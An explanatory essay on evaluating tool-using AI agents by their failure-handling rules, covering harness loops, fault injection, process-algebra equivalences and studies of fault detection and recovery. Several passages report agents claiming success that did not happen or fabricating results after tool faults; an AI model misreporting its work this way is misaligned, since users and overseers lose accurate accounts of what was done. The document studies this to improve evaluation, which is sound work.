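# Comparing tool-using AI agents by behaviour and by control structure

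## What a tool-using agent is and what its visible workflow shows

A tool-using AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, selects which other software to run and when. The model can only produce text, so a second program, the harness (some engineers say scaffold), carries out the actions specified in that text, such as looking up a customer, editing a file or changing a booking, and returns the result to the model as text.

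Evaluators mostly compare agents by giving them tasks with working tools and checking whether they finish. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) contrasts this with deployment, where services time out and results come back in the right format with the wrong content. Two agents can pass every test with working tools, taking the same steps in the same order, and still behave differently the first time a tool fails, because their rules for handling failure aren't used until then. Comparing agents by control structure means comparing those rules as well as the steps.

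### The loop between model and harness

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call the bare model stateless because it keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the harness has to supply the memory, tools and feedback. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle continues, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model responds with a closing message.

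During a run, the model receives information about the outside world only through text that the harness appends. The model's closing message stops the loop even if it is false, such as "I have added the file" when no file was added.

Harnesses also contain their own rules. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list limits on steps, cost and waiting time among the controls that production harnesses impose, so ordinary program code makes some of the decisions. They describe an agent as a model operating inside a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. "Agent" therefore means the pair, and the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent.

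Tool results have a structure too. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a public specification for connecting models to outside software, a result can carry free text, structured data with named fields, and a flag that marks a failure. In the specification's sample failure, the text explains that a departure date is invalid because it must be in the future, and gives the current date, which is enough for the model to correct its call. The harness should pass such errors on to the model. It may pass on or withhold protocol errors, which concern the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation of a development kit for the standard, describes protocol errors as never reaching the model. The harness should also check structured data against the format that the tool has declared, which catches a missing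 field but not a well-formed record for the wrong flight.

### Trajectories, faults and responses to faults

The trajectory of a run is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results, in order. Anthropic also calls it a transcript and includes the model's written reasoning. The visible workflow is only the order and content of the tool calls that an observer sees when nothing goes wrong. The final state is the condition of the outside world when the run ends, and it can contradict the last message in the trajectory. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

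An agent's control structure is the set of rules that pick its next action based on everything that has happened so far. These include rules for what counts as an error and what to do after one. A programmer may have written a rule into the harness, or the model may have learned it in training, in which case it does not appear in the code. An observer of a single run sees only the actions the rules produced in those circumstances.

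A fault is a tool failure or a wrong tool result. It may arise naturally, or a tester may cause it at a chosen step, which is called fault injection. A clean run is one with no injected faults. A loud fault comes with an explicit error message, while a quiet fault is a well-formed but wrong result. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, argued that most failures of the tools themselves are quiet. To catch a quiet fault, an agent has to compare the output with some expectation of what it should have been.

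Kraishan splits the response to a fault into stages and scores them separately. Detection means that the agent treats the tool result as a problem. Replanning means that its next action uses a different tool or different arguments (the values it passes to the tool) from the action that failed. Recovery means that the agent reaches the state the task requires despite the fault, though studies differ in what they count as recovery. Kraishan's strict criterion requires every field of the environment's final state to match the state that the same model reached on the same task in a clean run. This comparison is unreliable because models generate their output partly at random, and two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

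### Two agents change a flight

In a hypothetical example, a customer booked on a Tuesday flight asks to move to Thursday. Agents A and B have the same two tools, one that reads a reservation and one that updates it and returns a status ("success" or an error) and the updated record. Both agents read the reservation, call the update tool and tell the customer what happened, but they follow different rules.

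```
Agent A
  read the reservation
  reply = update(reservation, Thursday)
  if the reply times out:
      reply = update(reservation, Thursday)
  if reply.status is "success":  tell the customer "changed"
  else:                          tell the customer about the error
```

```
Agent B
  read the reservation
  reply = update(reservation, Thursday)
  if reply.status is an error:   tell the customer about it; stop
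  if the reply times out, or reply.record does not show Thursday:
      record = read the reservation
      if record does not show Thursday:
          tell the customer "change not confirmed"; stop
  tell the customer "changed"
```

Pseudocode makes these rules more exact than a real agent's would be. A model that behaves like B might do so only nine times in ten, and the timeout rule might be in the harness, outside the model's control. A and B could also run on the same model, with a few lines of harness code accounting for the whole difference.

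Suppose first that the tools work. Both agents read the reservation and find Tuesday. Both call the update tool with the same arguments and get back the status "success" and a record that shows Thursday. A looks at the status and tells the customer that the flight has changed. B checks that there was no error or timeout and that the record matches the request, then sends the customer the same message. The two runs have the same calls in the same order, with the same arguments, final state and closing message. B's comparison adds no call, because the record was already in the reply. Unless B writes the comparison down, even a thousand runs without tool failures would not reveal the difference.

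The table shows what the two rules produce when a tester injects one of four faults into the update step.

| Fault | Flight in the database after the first update call | Agent A | Agent B | Do A and B differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The update succeeds, but the reply times out | Thursday | Repeats the update and may book twice | Reads the reservation, finds Thursday, reports the change | Yes |
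| 2. The status is "success", but the returned record is unchanged | Tuesday | Reports a change that did not happen | Finds the mismatch, reads the reservation, reports that the change is not confirmed | Yes |
| 3. The tool returns an explicit "no seats" error | Tuesday | Reports the error | Reports the error | No |
| 4. The reply shows a correct record that the database never saved | Tuesday | Reports a change that did not happen | Reports a change that did not happen | No |

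Fault 1 is loud, but a timeout shows only that the caller stopped waiting. The booking may or may not have changed. Under the Model Context Protocol, a timeout raised in the caller's own software is a local error, and developers should make sure that nobody can mistake it for an error from the other side. In Kraishan's terms, A detects the fault but does not replan, since it repeats the call with the same arguments. The repeat is harmless if the tool sets the flight to Thursday, but not if it issues and charges for a new ticket on every call. Programmers call a tool that can be safely repeated idempotent. A tool's description can include a hint that the tool is idempotent, but the hint defaults to false (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a harness without further information cannot assume that a repeat is safe.

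B reads the reservation first and finds the Thursday booking. Its rule can also fail. If the airline's system is just slow, B may read the reservation a few seconds before the change goes through, find Tuesday, and tell the customer that the change is not confirmed.

With fault 2, the reply contains counterevidence, an observation sufficient to show that the faulty result is wrong. A receives the unchanged record but doesn't use it. B detects the fault and replans but doesn't recover, since the customer still has the Tuesday seat. (In Kraishan's quiet fault, by contrast, the tool updates the environment correctly but the agent receives a false value.) A grader who looked only at the database would fail both agents, because both records still show Tuesday. The agents differ in what they tell the customer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats this difference as crucial because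 people or systems later in the process can repair a failure that an agent reports honestly, but not one that it hides with a made-up result. A's message is a borderline case of making things up because the status supported it, although the record beside the status refuted it.

Fault 3 does not distinguish the two agents, because both rules have a branch for explicit errors and the branches do the same thing. The agents would therefore score the same on a test suite made up entirely of refusals, and the equal scores would accurately reflect how they handle refusals.

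Under fault 4, both agents fail in the same way. B reads the reservation again only after a mismatch or a timeout, and here the returned record matches the request, so B's extra check never runs. An agent C that reads the reservation after every update and reports what it finds would see Tuesday and detect the error. C needs an additional call on every booking, and that call helps only if it reads from the database itself and not from the faulty copy that produced the first reply.

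C's clean run goes read, update, read, tell, so an observer can distinguish it from A and B without injecting a fault. Yet under faults 1 and 2, B and C make the same calls in the same order and send the customer the same message. A and B have the same workflow in a clean run but behave differently under those two faults. The workflow seen in a clean run can therefore mislead an observer about whether two agents will behave alike under a fault.

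Looking alike would be enough if the airline's system never lost a reply and never returned a false "success". The difference between A and B would then have no consequences, and A is the simpler program. But suppose the system loses one reply in 500, always after the update has gone through, and each agent handles 1,000 changes a day. A would then repeat about two completed updates a day, and if the tool issues a ticket on every call, two customers would pay twice. A clean run with the right final state does show that an agent can change a booking when the tools work, and for some decisions that is all an evaluator needs to know. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that a single correct output proves nothing about an agent and that an evaluation has to look at consistency, failure modes and sensitivity to change. That seems right for decisions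 about deployment but too strong as a general rule.

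## Four ways in which two agents can be the same

Two agents may produce the same result, take the same steps while the tools work, respond the same way whatever happens, or work the same way internally. Each standard is stricter than the one before. The flight-changing agents from the previous section show how two agents can meet one standard but not the next. A repeats an update that has timed out, B compares the returned record with the request, and C reads the reservation again after every update.

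| Grade | Definition | A pair that meets it and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | With working tools, both agents reach each possible final state of a task equally often | A and C: both move the passenger to Thursday, but C makes an extra call |
| Same trajectories in normal conditions | In clean runs, both agents produce each possible sequence of messages, calls and results equally often | A and B: they act alike until a reply times out or shows the wrong record |
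| Same responses in every condition | Whatever has happened so far, faults included, both agents take each possible next action with the same probability | Two versions of B: in one the model learned the check, in the other a programmer wrote it into the harness |
| Same mechanism | Both agents arrive at their actions by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations | None, since this is the strictest grade |

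The definitions use frequencies because an agent's runs vary at random. If they required every run to match, an agent would not count as the same as itself. Equal benchmark scores do not make two agents the same under any of the four grades, because two agents that each complete 80 tasks out of 100 may fail on different tasks.

### What clean runs leave open

Two definitions make the difference between A and B exact. An agent's history is everything it has received and done so far in a run, including the user's request, its own calls, the results and any timeouts. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. The policy describes the agent's control structure mathematically, so it covers the harness's rules as well as the model's.

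The probability of a trajectory is a product with two factors for each step:

```
P(trajectory) = product over all steps of
    policy(action | history) × environment(result | history, action)
```

Two agents that work with the same tools and users share the second factor. A trajectory can therefore have a different probability under each agent only if their policies differ on some history that the trajectory passes through. Clean runs show how a policy behaves only on histories that occur without faults.

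Suppose that A and B agree on every fault-free history, that each tool call fails independently with probability e, and that a run has T calls. A run then contains no fault with probability (1 − e)^T, and both agents produce each fault-free trajectory equally often. Any disagreement has to come from the remaining runs. For any event, such as "the customer pays twice", this gives

```
|P_A(event) − P_B(event)|  ≤  1 − (1 − e)^T
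```

Statisticians call the largest such gap between two distributions their total variation distance.

If a tool loses one reply in 500, e is 0.002. With ten calls per run, (0.998)^10 is about 0.980, so the bound is about 0.020, or 2%. Even if one agent recovered from every fault and the other from none, their success rates in normal use would differ by at most two percentage points. By comparison, on a benchmark of 100 tasks, the score of an agent that passes about 80% of them typically varies by four points either way by chance. An observer who saw one run, and knew that A and B were equally likely to have produced it, could guess which one did correctly at most 51% of the time.

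The bound rises with the number of calls. At the same failure rate, it is 18% for a run of 100 calls and 45% for a run of 300, so a programming agent that makes hundreds of calls will often show its error handling in ordinary use. The bound also rises with the failure rate, and a tester can remove it by injecting a fault into every run, because no run is then fault-free.

Real faults tend to cluster, since an outage can break many calls in a row, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. Even without independence, the chance of at least one fault in a run is at most T × e, a slightly looser bound that is again 2% here.

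Some faults can't reveal a difference between A and B even when they occur. In the previous section's fourth fault, the agent sees a correct-looking record that the database never saved. Its history is then the same as in a clean run, so two agents that agree on clean histories must also agree on this one.

### Equal traces, different choices

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in deciding when two interacting machines should count as the same. One simple answer is to compare their traces, the sequences of actions that each machine can perform. Robin Milner, a founder of the theory of interacting processes, wanted a stronger test and used a pair of machines to show why. Yodaiken (2026) quotes his example in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*. In it, an experimenter presses lettered buttons that may be locked or unlocked.

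Pressing button a on one machine unlocks both b and c. Pressing a on the other sometimes unlocks only b and sometimes only c. Both machines can perform a then b, and a then c then d, according to the list of transitions in *process algebra versus state machines part 1* (2016). Their traces are equal, but an experimenter who presses a will sometimes find b locked on the second machine and never on the first.

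Teachers often use a vending machine instead. In Tribastone's lecture slides, *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation*, an open machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose coffee or tea, while a committed machine selects one of the two drinks when the coin goes in. A record of sales shows the same two sequences for both machines, coin then coffee and coin then tea. But a customer who will drink only coffee can always get it from the open machine, while the committed machine sometimes takes the coin and then offers only tea.

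*Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) defines equivalence using tests, which are observers like this customer. A test interacts with a process and reports success in some of the possible runs. A process *may* satisfy the test if at least one run succeeds, and *must* satisfy it if every run does. Two processes are testing equivalent if they may satisfy the same tests and must satisfy the same tests. Both vending machines may satisfy the coffee drinker, but only the open one must. Runs that get stuck and runs that go on forever without success count equally as failures. It would also be sensible to score an agent this way when it endlessly retries a broken tool.

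The "may" half of the definition underlies the theory of traces, according to *Process Behaviour* (2010). That fits the example, since a sales record shows what can happen but not what a particular customer can rely on. "May" and "must" are too coarse for language-model agents. They don't distinguish an agent that recovers from a fault nine times in ten from one that recovers one time in ten, since both may recover and neither must. The table above therefore defines the grades by probabilities.

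Yodaiken disputes Milner's claim that standard automata theory could not handle this example. Yodaiken replies that the two machines look alike only if the experimenter treats them as recognisers, devices that only indicate whether a sequence of inputs is acceptable. In the 1950s, Edward Moore had already studied machines that give an output in every state. If that output lists the unlocked buttons, the experimenter can tell Milner's two machines apart without opening them. Yodaiken seems right, and the reply is also useful in practice because it traces the apparent sameness to what the experimenter could record.

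### What the observer may do

*The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven definitions of equivalence from the literature by imagining a black box with different controls on the front. (The later full version, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen.) The simplest box has only a display that shows the current action. Others have a switch for blocking each action, a lamp that lights up when an action is available, or a button that undoes the last step. With more controls, an observer can generally distinguish more machines. The table gives five of the definitions, each with a rough counterpart for testing agents.

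| What the observer may do | Equivalence | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the sequence of actions | Trace | Read a log of tool calls |
| Also see that the machine has stopped | Completed trace | Read a log that marks the end of each run |
| Also block chosen actions and see the machine get stuck | Failures | Switch off chosen tools and see whether the agent gets stuck |
| Also copy the machine in mid-run and observe each copy | Ready simulation | Save a run after a call and continue it several times |
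| Also make sure that the copies follow every choice open to the machine | Bisimulation | Continue every saved run under every random outcome |

Failures equivalence is the same as De Nicola and Hennessy's testing equivalence for the processes in van Glabbeek's paper, which do one thing at a time and have finitely many options at each step.

Bisimulation is the strictest of the eleven. Two machines are bisimilar if an observer can pair up their states, including the starting states, so that whenever one machine can take an action from a paired state, the other can take the same action from the partner state, and the resulting states are also paired. Milner's two machines are not bisimilar. After a, one machine is in a state where both b and c are unlocked, and this state has no partner because the other machine can only reach states where one of them is locked.

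To test for bisimulation from the outside, an observer has to see every choice the machine could make. Milner imagined that the weather determines each choice and that the experimenter controls the weather. Van Glabbeek describes a different proposal by Larsen and Skou, which assumes that every choice has some probability, so an observer who repeats the experiment often enough will almost certainly see them all. Van Glabbeek reports the objection that such powers are unrealistic, and adds that an observer who had them could learn more than bisimulation requires, including the probabilities themselves. Running a language-model agent repeatedly is a version of Larsen and Skou's method, and the evaluator usually wants to know the probabilities.

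The definitions can't all be ranked from least to most strict. An observer who can copy a machine but can't block its actions will distinguish some machines that an observer with switches cannot, and the reverse is also true. The right definition depends on the environment in which the system will run and on what its user cares about, and van Glabbeek doesn't think any one of them is the true definition of sameness.

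### Choosing a fallback early or late

Milner's example also applies to agents that can respond to a fault in more than one way. Suppose two agents look up reservations in a main database, and both can fall back on a backup database or a human clerk. One, the early agent, picks a fallback at random before its first call. The other, the late agent, waits until the main database fails, then picks at random from the services that the error message lists as still running.

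While both fallbacks work, the logs of the two agents contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The main database fails, then either the backup or the clerk answers. A tester who only broke the main database would therefore find no difference between the agents. But if the backup is also down, the late agent always goes to the clerk, while the early agent calls the backup half the time and, unless it has a further rule, gets stuck. In De Nicola and Hennessy's terms, both agents may complete the task, but only the late agent must. The agents' policies differ on one kind of history, in which the error message lists only the clerk, so they don't have the same responses in every condition.

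The two agents become much harder to separate if the error message contains no information about which services are running and the late agent picks a fallback at random when it sees the error. Both agents then use each fallback half the time after every history of calls and results. They have the same responses in every condition, so no test that runs from beginning to end can show when either agent made its choice.

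Van Glabbeek describes two machines with this structure. Both perform a, then b, then either c or d, but one chooses between c and d when it performs a, and the other chooses when it performs b. A tester can detect the difference by copying the machines, but not by using switches and lamps. For the agents, this would mean saving each one just after it sends the first call and continuing ten copies from there, with the main database failing in all of them. All ten copies of the early agent would use the same fallback, while the copies of the late agent would use a mixture in all but about one in 512 attempts.

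With a language-model agent, the tester also has to decide what to copy. The model keeps nothing between queries, so an early choice has to be stored either in the text the harness sends back to the model or in the harness's own variables. If the agent wrote "use the backup if this fails" in its plan, a tester who reads the plan can see the choice in the history. If the choice is in a harness variable, a tester who copies only the text will lose it, and the copied agent may behave differently from the original. Two agents can therefore have the same policy relative to a log of tool calls but different policies relative to a fuller record.

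### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Cognitive scientists developed their own version of this distinction to compare computer models with human minds. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zenon Pylyshyn. In Pylyshyn's sense, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations.

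The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes (the computational level), how it computes it (the algorithmic level), and what physical device does the work (the physical level). Richardson and colleagues place weak equivalence at the computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence at the algorithmic level. Two copies of the same agent on different servers would differ only at the physical level, so they would still be strongly equivalent.

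The two versions of B in the first table are weakly equivalent. In one, the check is spread across the weights of a neural network, while in the other it is a line of code that compares two dates. They would behave identically only if the model always followed the rule, which real models rarely do.

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in 1981. His machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length, and answers each remark by looking up the conversation so far. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. An equivalent agent would hold a table with one entry for every possible history, and could match B on all of them without comparing a record with a request. Nobody could build it, since a single tool result of 100 characters, drawn from 64 symbols, has more than 10^180 possible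 values. But an airline that had such a table would get exactly the service that B provides, as long as no run exceeded the table's length.

Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too strict for comparing AI systems with people, and rename it hard equivalence. They argue that a neural network trained on text is unlikely to use the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't need to, since different kinds of intelligence are valuable partly because they do things differently. But they also consider weak equivalence too lenient, because matching outputs don't show how either system produced them.

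Their alternative, which they call strong equivalence, is a match on seven features of how a system works something out. The system tries and revises solutions, returns to the same work over time, tolerates uncertainty, responds to the material it is working on, judges which problems are worth solving, answers to others, and is changed by the experience. Two systems can share a feature but realise it by different means, as a painter and an ant colony do when each responds to its surroundings.

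Their main illustration is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts what people do better than models designed for those tasks, including on tasks outside its training. But it often still matches people's original choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. In terms of the four grades, the experiments found agreement in normal conditions and then changed the conditions.

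The argument against hard equivalence is weaker when both systems are software, because two agents can match in mechanism by sharing a model, a prompt and every line of harness code. But requiring that match is too strict for a developer who replaces an old model with a new one and wants to know whether the agent still handles errors. Comparing features is more useful here, because the developer can check whether the new agent still revises its approach when a result contradicts its plan.

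Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the features with "process audits", though they have not yet run one. One probe introduces new information partway through a task, much like injecting a fault, and scores whether the system revises its approach. But this score depends only on behaviour, so two agents that responded identically in every condition would get the same score, as would Block's table. Richardson and colleagues sometimes also consider how an agent works inside. They classify agents that read back their own notes as only displaying the ability to learn from experience, because what was learned is in the notes and the solver itself has not changed. A behavioural audit can support that judgement only by removing the notes, as another of their probes does.

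### Whether structure matters apart from behaviour

One could object that this attention to mechanism is misplaced, because what happens inside an agent can matter only through what the agent does. Yodaiken quotes Moore's engineering version of this argument. If a designer finds that no experiment can distinguish a planned machine from one with fewer states, they might as well build the simpler one.

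Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, defends a related philosophical view in an argument about AI systems that take over parts of a person's thinking. Zhao assumes that if a mental function appears in learnable patterns of behaviour, it needs nothing invisible in behaviour to operate. Zhao calls this assumption the "no behaviorally invisible residual" hypothesis and says that evidence could refute it.

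The objection is correct for agents that agree on every history. The probability of a trajectory depends only on the policy and the environment, so two agents with the same policy will make the same double bookings and send the same false messages equally often, whatever the airline's systems do. (An evaluator who cares about speed or cost can include them in the record.) The internal difference might matter if somebody modified the agents, since replacing the model could remove a learned check but leave a programmed one. But the modified agents would then have different policies, so their behaviour would differ too.

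However, no finite test can establish that two agents agree on every history. For any set of tests that B passes, we could add a rule that makes B report success without checking after one particular history that the tests leave out, such as a timeout, then a record with a misspelled name, then a second timeout. The altered agent would still pass every test in the set. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so the number of possible histories is finite, but there are far too many to test. Tests can also miss random behaviour. If an agent has a 1% chance of inventing a result after a certain fault, 100 repetitions of that fault will miss the behaviour about 37% of the time.

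Zhao faces a version of the same problem. A lookup table that gives the right output for every observed input is indistinguishable on those inputs from the system it imitates. Zhao therefore also requires the system to respond appropriately to new inputs and its internal representations to have relations that correspond to those in the domain. For example, options that the person judges similar might be represented close together. Zhao explicitly defends the behavioural view but still requires some evidence about structure.

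Such evidence can let a tester conclude much more from a limited number of tests. A standard result in automata theory is that if two deterministic machines with n states each differ at all, they differ on some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs. A tester who knows n, has a finite list of possible inputs and can restart the machines can therefore prove them equivalent with finitely many tests. No finite number of tests is enough if the tester doesn't know n. Harness code can give a similar guarantee on a smaller scale. If the code sends every timeout through the same branch, and that branch uses nothing else from the history, one test of a timeout shows what the harness will do after all of them. One test can't show this for a language model, because its response to a timeout can depend on any word that came before it.

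## Noticing a fault, and why it is separate from recovering

An agent can detect a fault by reading an error message, or by comparing the result with what the task implies and finding that they don't fit. Agent A in the flight-changing example does only the first, while agent B does both. To recover from the fault, the agent still has to choose a suitable next step, and that step has to work.

### Reading the message and checking the content

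Reading an error message takes almost no knowledge of the task. "Service unavailable" means the same thing whether the agent is booking a flight or searching for a file. But the message has to arrive in a recognisable form, and any layer of software between the model and the tool can prevent that. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, treats a silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an automatic rule-based detector that checks tool results. It flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, including some that were marked as successful but contained a web server's error.

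To check the content of a result, an agent needs an expectation that a wrong result would violate. Some expectations come from general knowledge, such as that a shop can't have minus five items in stock. Others come only from the task. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reports a viewer's main interest as "blockchain". The viewer mostly watches videos about local football, one of which mentioned blockchain-based tokens for fans. "Blockchain" would be a plausible interest for another viewer, so an agent can only catch the mistake by remembering what this viewer watches.

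Programmed checks have the same weakness. *Outcome Monitors* tests its detector on injected faults copied from real incidents. The detector caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 hidden inside plausible text. Any check of the content also needs counterevidence to work.

### Scoring each stage separately

Kraishan compared loud and quiet faults on the same tasks. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. Kraishan sampled 24 tasks, with a median of five user requests each, and placed a layer of software between the agents and the services that could inject one of four faults:

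- a timeout error
- a missing tool, which the layer reported as unavailable
- a renamed parameter, which made the layer reject the call with an "unknown argument" error
- a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item removed

The first three are loud and the fourth is quiet. Each fault fired once, usually early in the run.

The six models were three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which reasons at length before it answers, and a standard "instruct" model. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model ran every task twice under the four faults and twice without a fault, which made 240 runs per model. The Claude pair then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, bringing the total across all models to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the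 fault never fired, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

To score detection, a second language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also coded 92 runs by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. That is good enough to compare large groups of runs, but the scores for many individual runs remain uncertain.

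Kraishan scored the other stages from the record of each run. As defined earlier, replanning meant a changed next action, and recovery meant a final state identical to that of a clean run. Repetition meant three or more calls in a row to the same tool after the fault.

| Condition | Detected | Recovered | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
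| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents detected 91.3% of loud faults but only 58.8% of wrong values. Detection rates for the three kinds of loud fault were within half a percentage point of each other, even though these faults call for different responses. Wrong values are most fairly compared with timeouts, because both fired at the same median step, while the other two faults fired later.

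Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the clean runs in which the call had succeeded (first row), so some of the apparent detections of wrong values are probably false alarms. If false alarms were equally common in every condition and unrelated to real detection, the agents would have truly caught about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the loud faults.

Agents noticed a missing tool as often as a timeout but recovered from it much less often, because retrying doesn't bring it back. They noticed wrong values least often but recovered from them about as often as from timeouts. For every fault except the missing tool, recovery was within the normal variation between clean runs, which explains the 63.3% in the first row.

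The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values may overstate how well agents handled them. This fault left the simulated service intact, so an agent could read a wrong account balance, repeat it to the user, and still count as recovered because every record ended in the right state.

Agents rarely got stuck in exact loops. Only 0.8% to 1.8% of the runs with a fault contained three identical calls in a row, so agents that repeated themselves mostly called the same tool with new arguments. Kraishan stopped every run after 15 tool calls, a limit that 27% of runs reached, and some of those agents might have recovered with more calls.

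### Reasoning models noticed less and changed course more

Kraishan matched each reasoning model, which deliberates for longer, with the instruct model from its own family on the same task and fault, which gave 450 pairs of runs. The reasoning models' detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower, and their replanning rate was 10.4 points higher. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher, so the experiment found no reliable difference in recovery.

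Much of this result comes from one family. The Qwen reasoning model was 16.6 points lower on detection and 17.8 points higher on replanning. Claude's detection gap was 6.2 points and depended on which statistical model Kraishan used. DeepSeek's 4.0-point gap could easily be chance. Its reasoning model also sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never ran.

The way Kraishan measured detection and replanning may also have contributed. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. A reasoning model does much of its work before its visible reply, so it may be more likely to notice a fault and respond to it without mentioning it. An agent that accepted a wrong value and moved on to the next step would also count as having replanned. The results are good evidence against assuming that a reasoning model is safer when tools fail, but weaker evidence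 that deliberation makes a model less observant.

### Why noticing seemed to make no difference

Agents that noticed the fault recovered in 55.6% of runs, and agents that didn't notice recovered in 55.7%. The two groups met different mixtures of faults, so comparing these rates doesn't show whether noticing helps. About two thirds of the unnoticed faults were wrong values, which did no damage to the final state. The noticed faults included nearly all the missing tools, from which agents seldom recovered.

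The table above allows a rough check of whether noticing a fault helps agents recover. If noticing had no effect, agents would recover from each kind of fault at the same rate whether they noticed it or not. The agents that noticed would then have recovered in about 55.1% of runs and the others in about 58.1%, because the two groups met different mixtures of faults. The two groups were actually level, so the agents that noticed did slightly better than their mixture of faults would predict.

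Kraishan's own analysis supports this. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. After Kraishan also adjusted for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be chance (p = 0.098). So part of the association exists because some models are better at both noticing and recovering. Even a clear association wouldn't prove that noticing causes recovery, since an agent may notice more faults on tasks that it understands well and would have finished anyway. A better test would be to make agents notice faults more often and measure whether they then complete more tasks.

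### Faults that go away and faults that last

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, classify faults as loud or quiet and as temporary or permanent. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, introduced at a step fixed in advance. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, so repeating the call works. A permanent fault affects every call, so the agent has to find another route or, if there is none, stop and say so.

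ToolMaze counts any of these appropriate responses as recovery, and calculates the rate only from runs that met the fault. These are the averages for nine models that had received a warning about tool failures:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet | 28% | 18% |

The left-hand column is the best evidence of whether agents notice a fault. An agent can recover from either temporary fault by calling the same tool again, so the 54-point gap probably comes mainly from agents that didn't realise they needed to retry. The top row is better evidence of how well agents choose a response. Both faults come with an error message, but agents recovered less than half as often when a second attempt couldn't work.

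The rates combine noticing a fault with responding to it, so they can't show which of the two a particular agent failed to do. Zhu and colleagues describe one run in which the model recognised that a tool kept returning corrupted data but still went on to the next tool. ToolMaze would score that run the same as one in which the model noticed nothing.

Recovery was easiest on tasks where one step had a direct substitute, and harder on simple chains without alternatives and on tasks with many possible routes. Among six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in completing tasks without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. This is weak evidence for a general rule about size, because there were only six models and they came from different developers.

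The benchmark's harness also had a flaw. If a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports the problem and corrects it for a separate set of experiments. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from the harness, although the flaw affected runs both with and without faults.

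### When a warning helps

The studies disagree about whether telling an agent to be careful makes it detect more faults. Kraishan added one line to the two Claude models' instructions, telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both well within chance. Detection of wrong values alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

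A similar warning had worked well in *Tools Fail*. There, five models answered 300 arithmetic problems using a broken calculator that changed a digit, shifted the size of the answer or reversed its sign. GPT-3.5 could solve 85.3% of the problems without a calculator but only 22.7% with the broken one, because it often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification. *Tools Fail* then added a warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 had already been less likely to accept the calculator's wrong answers, and it improved only from 86% to 89%.

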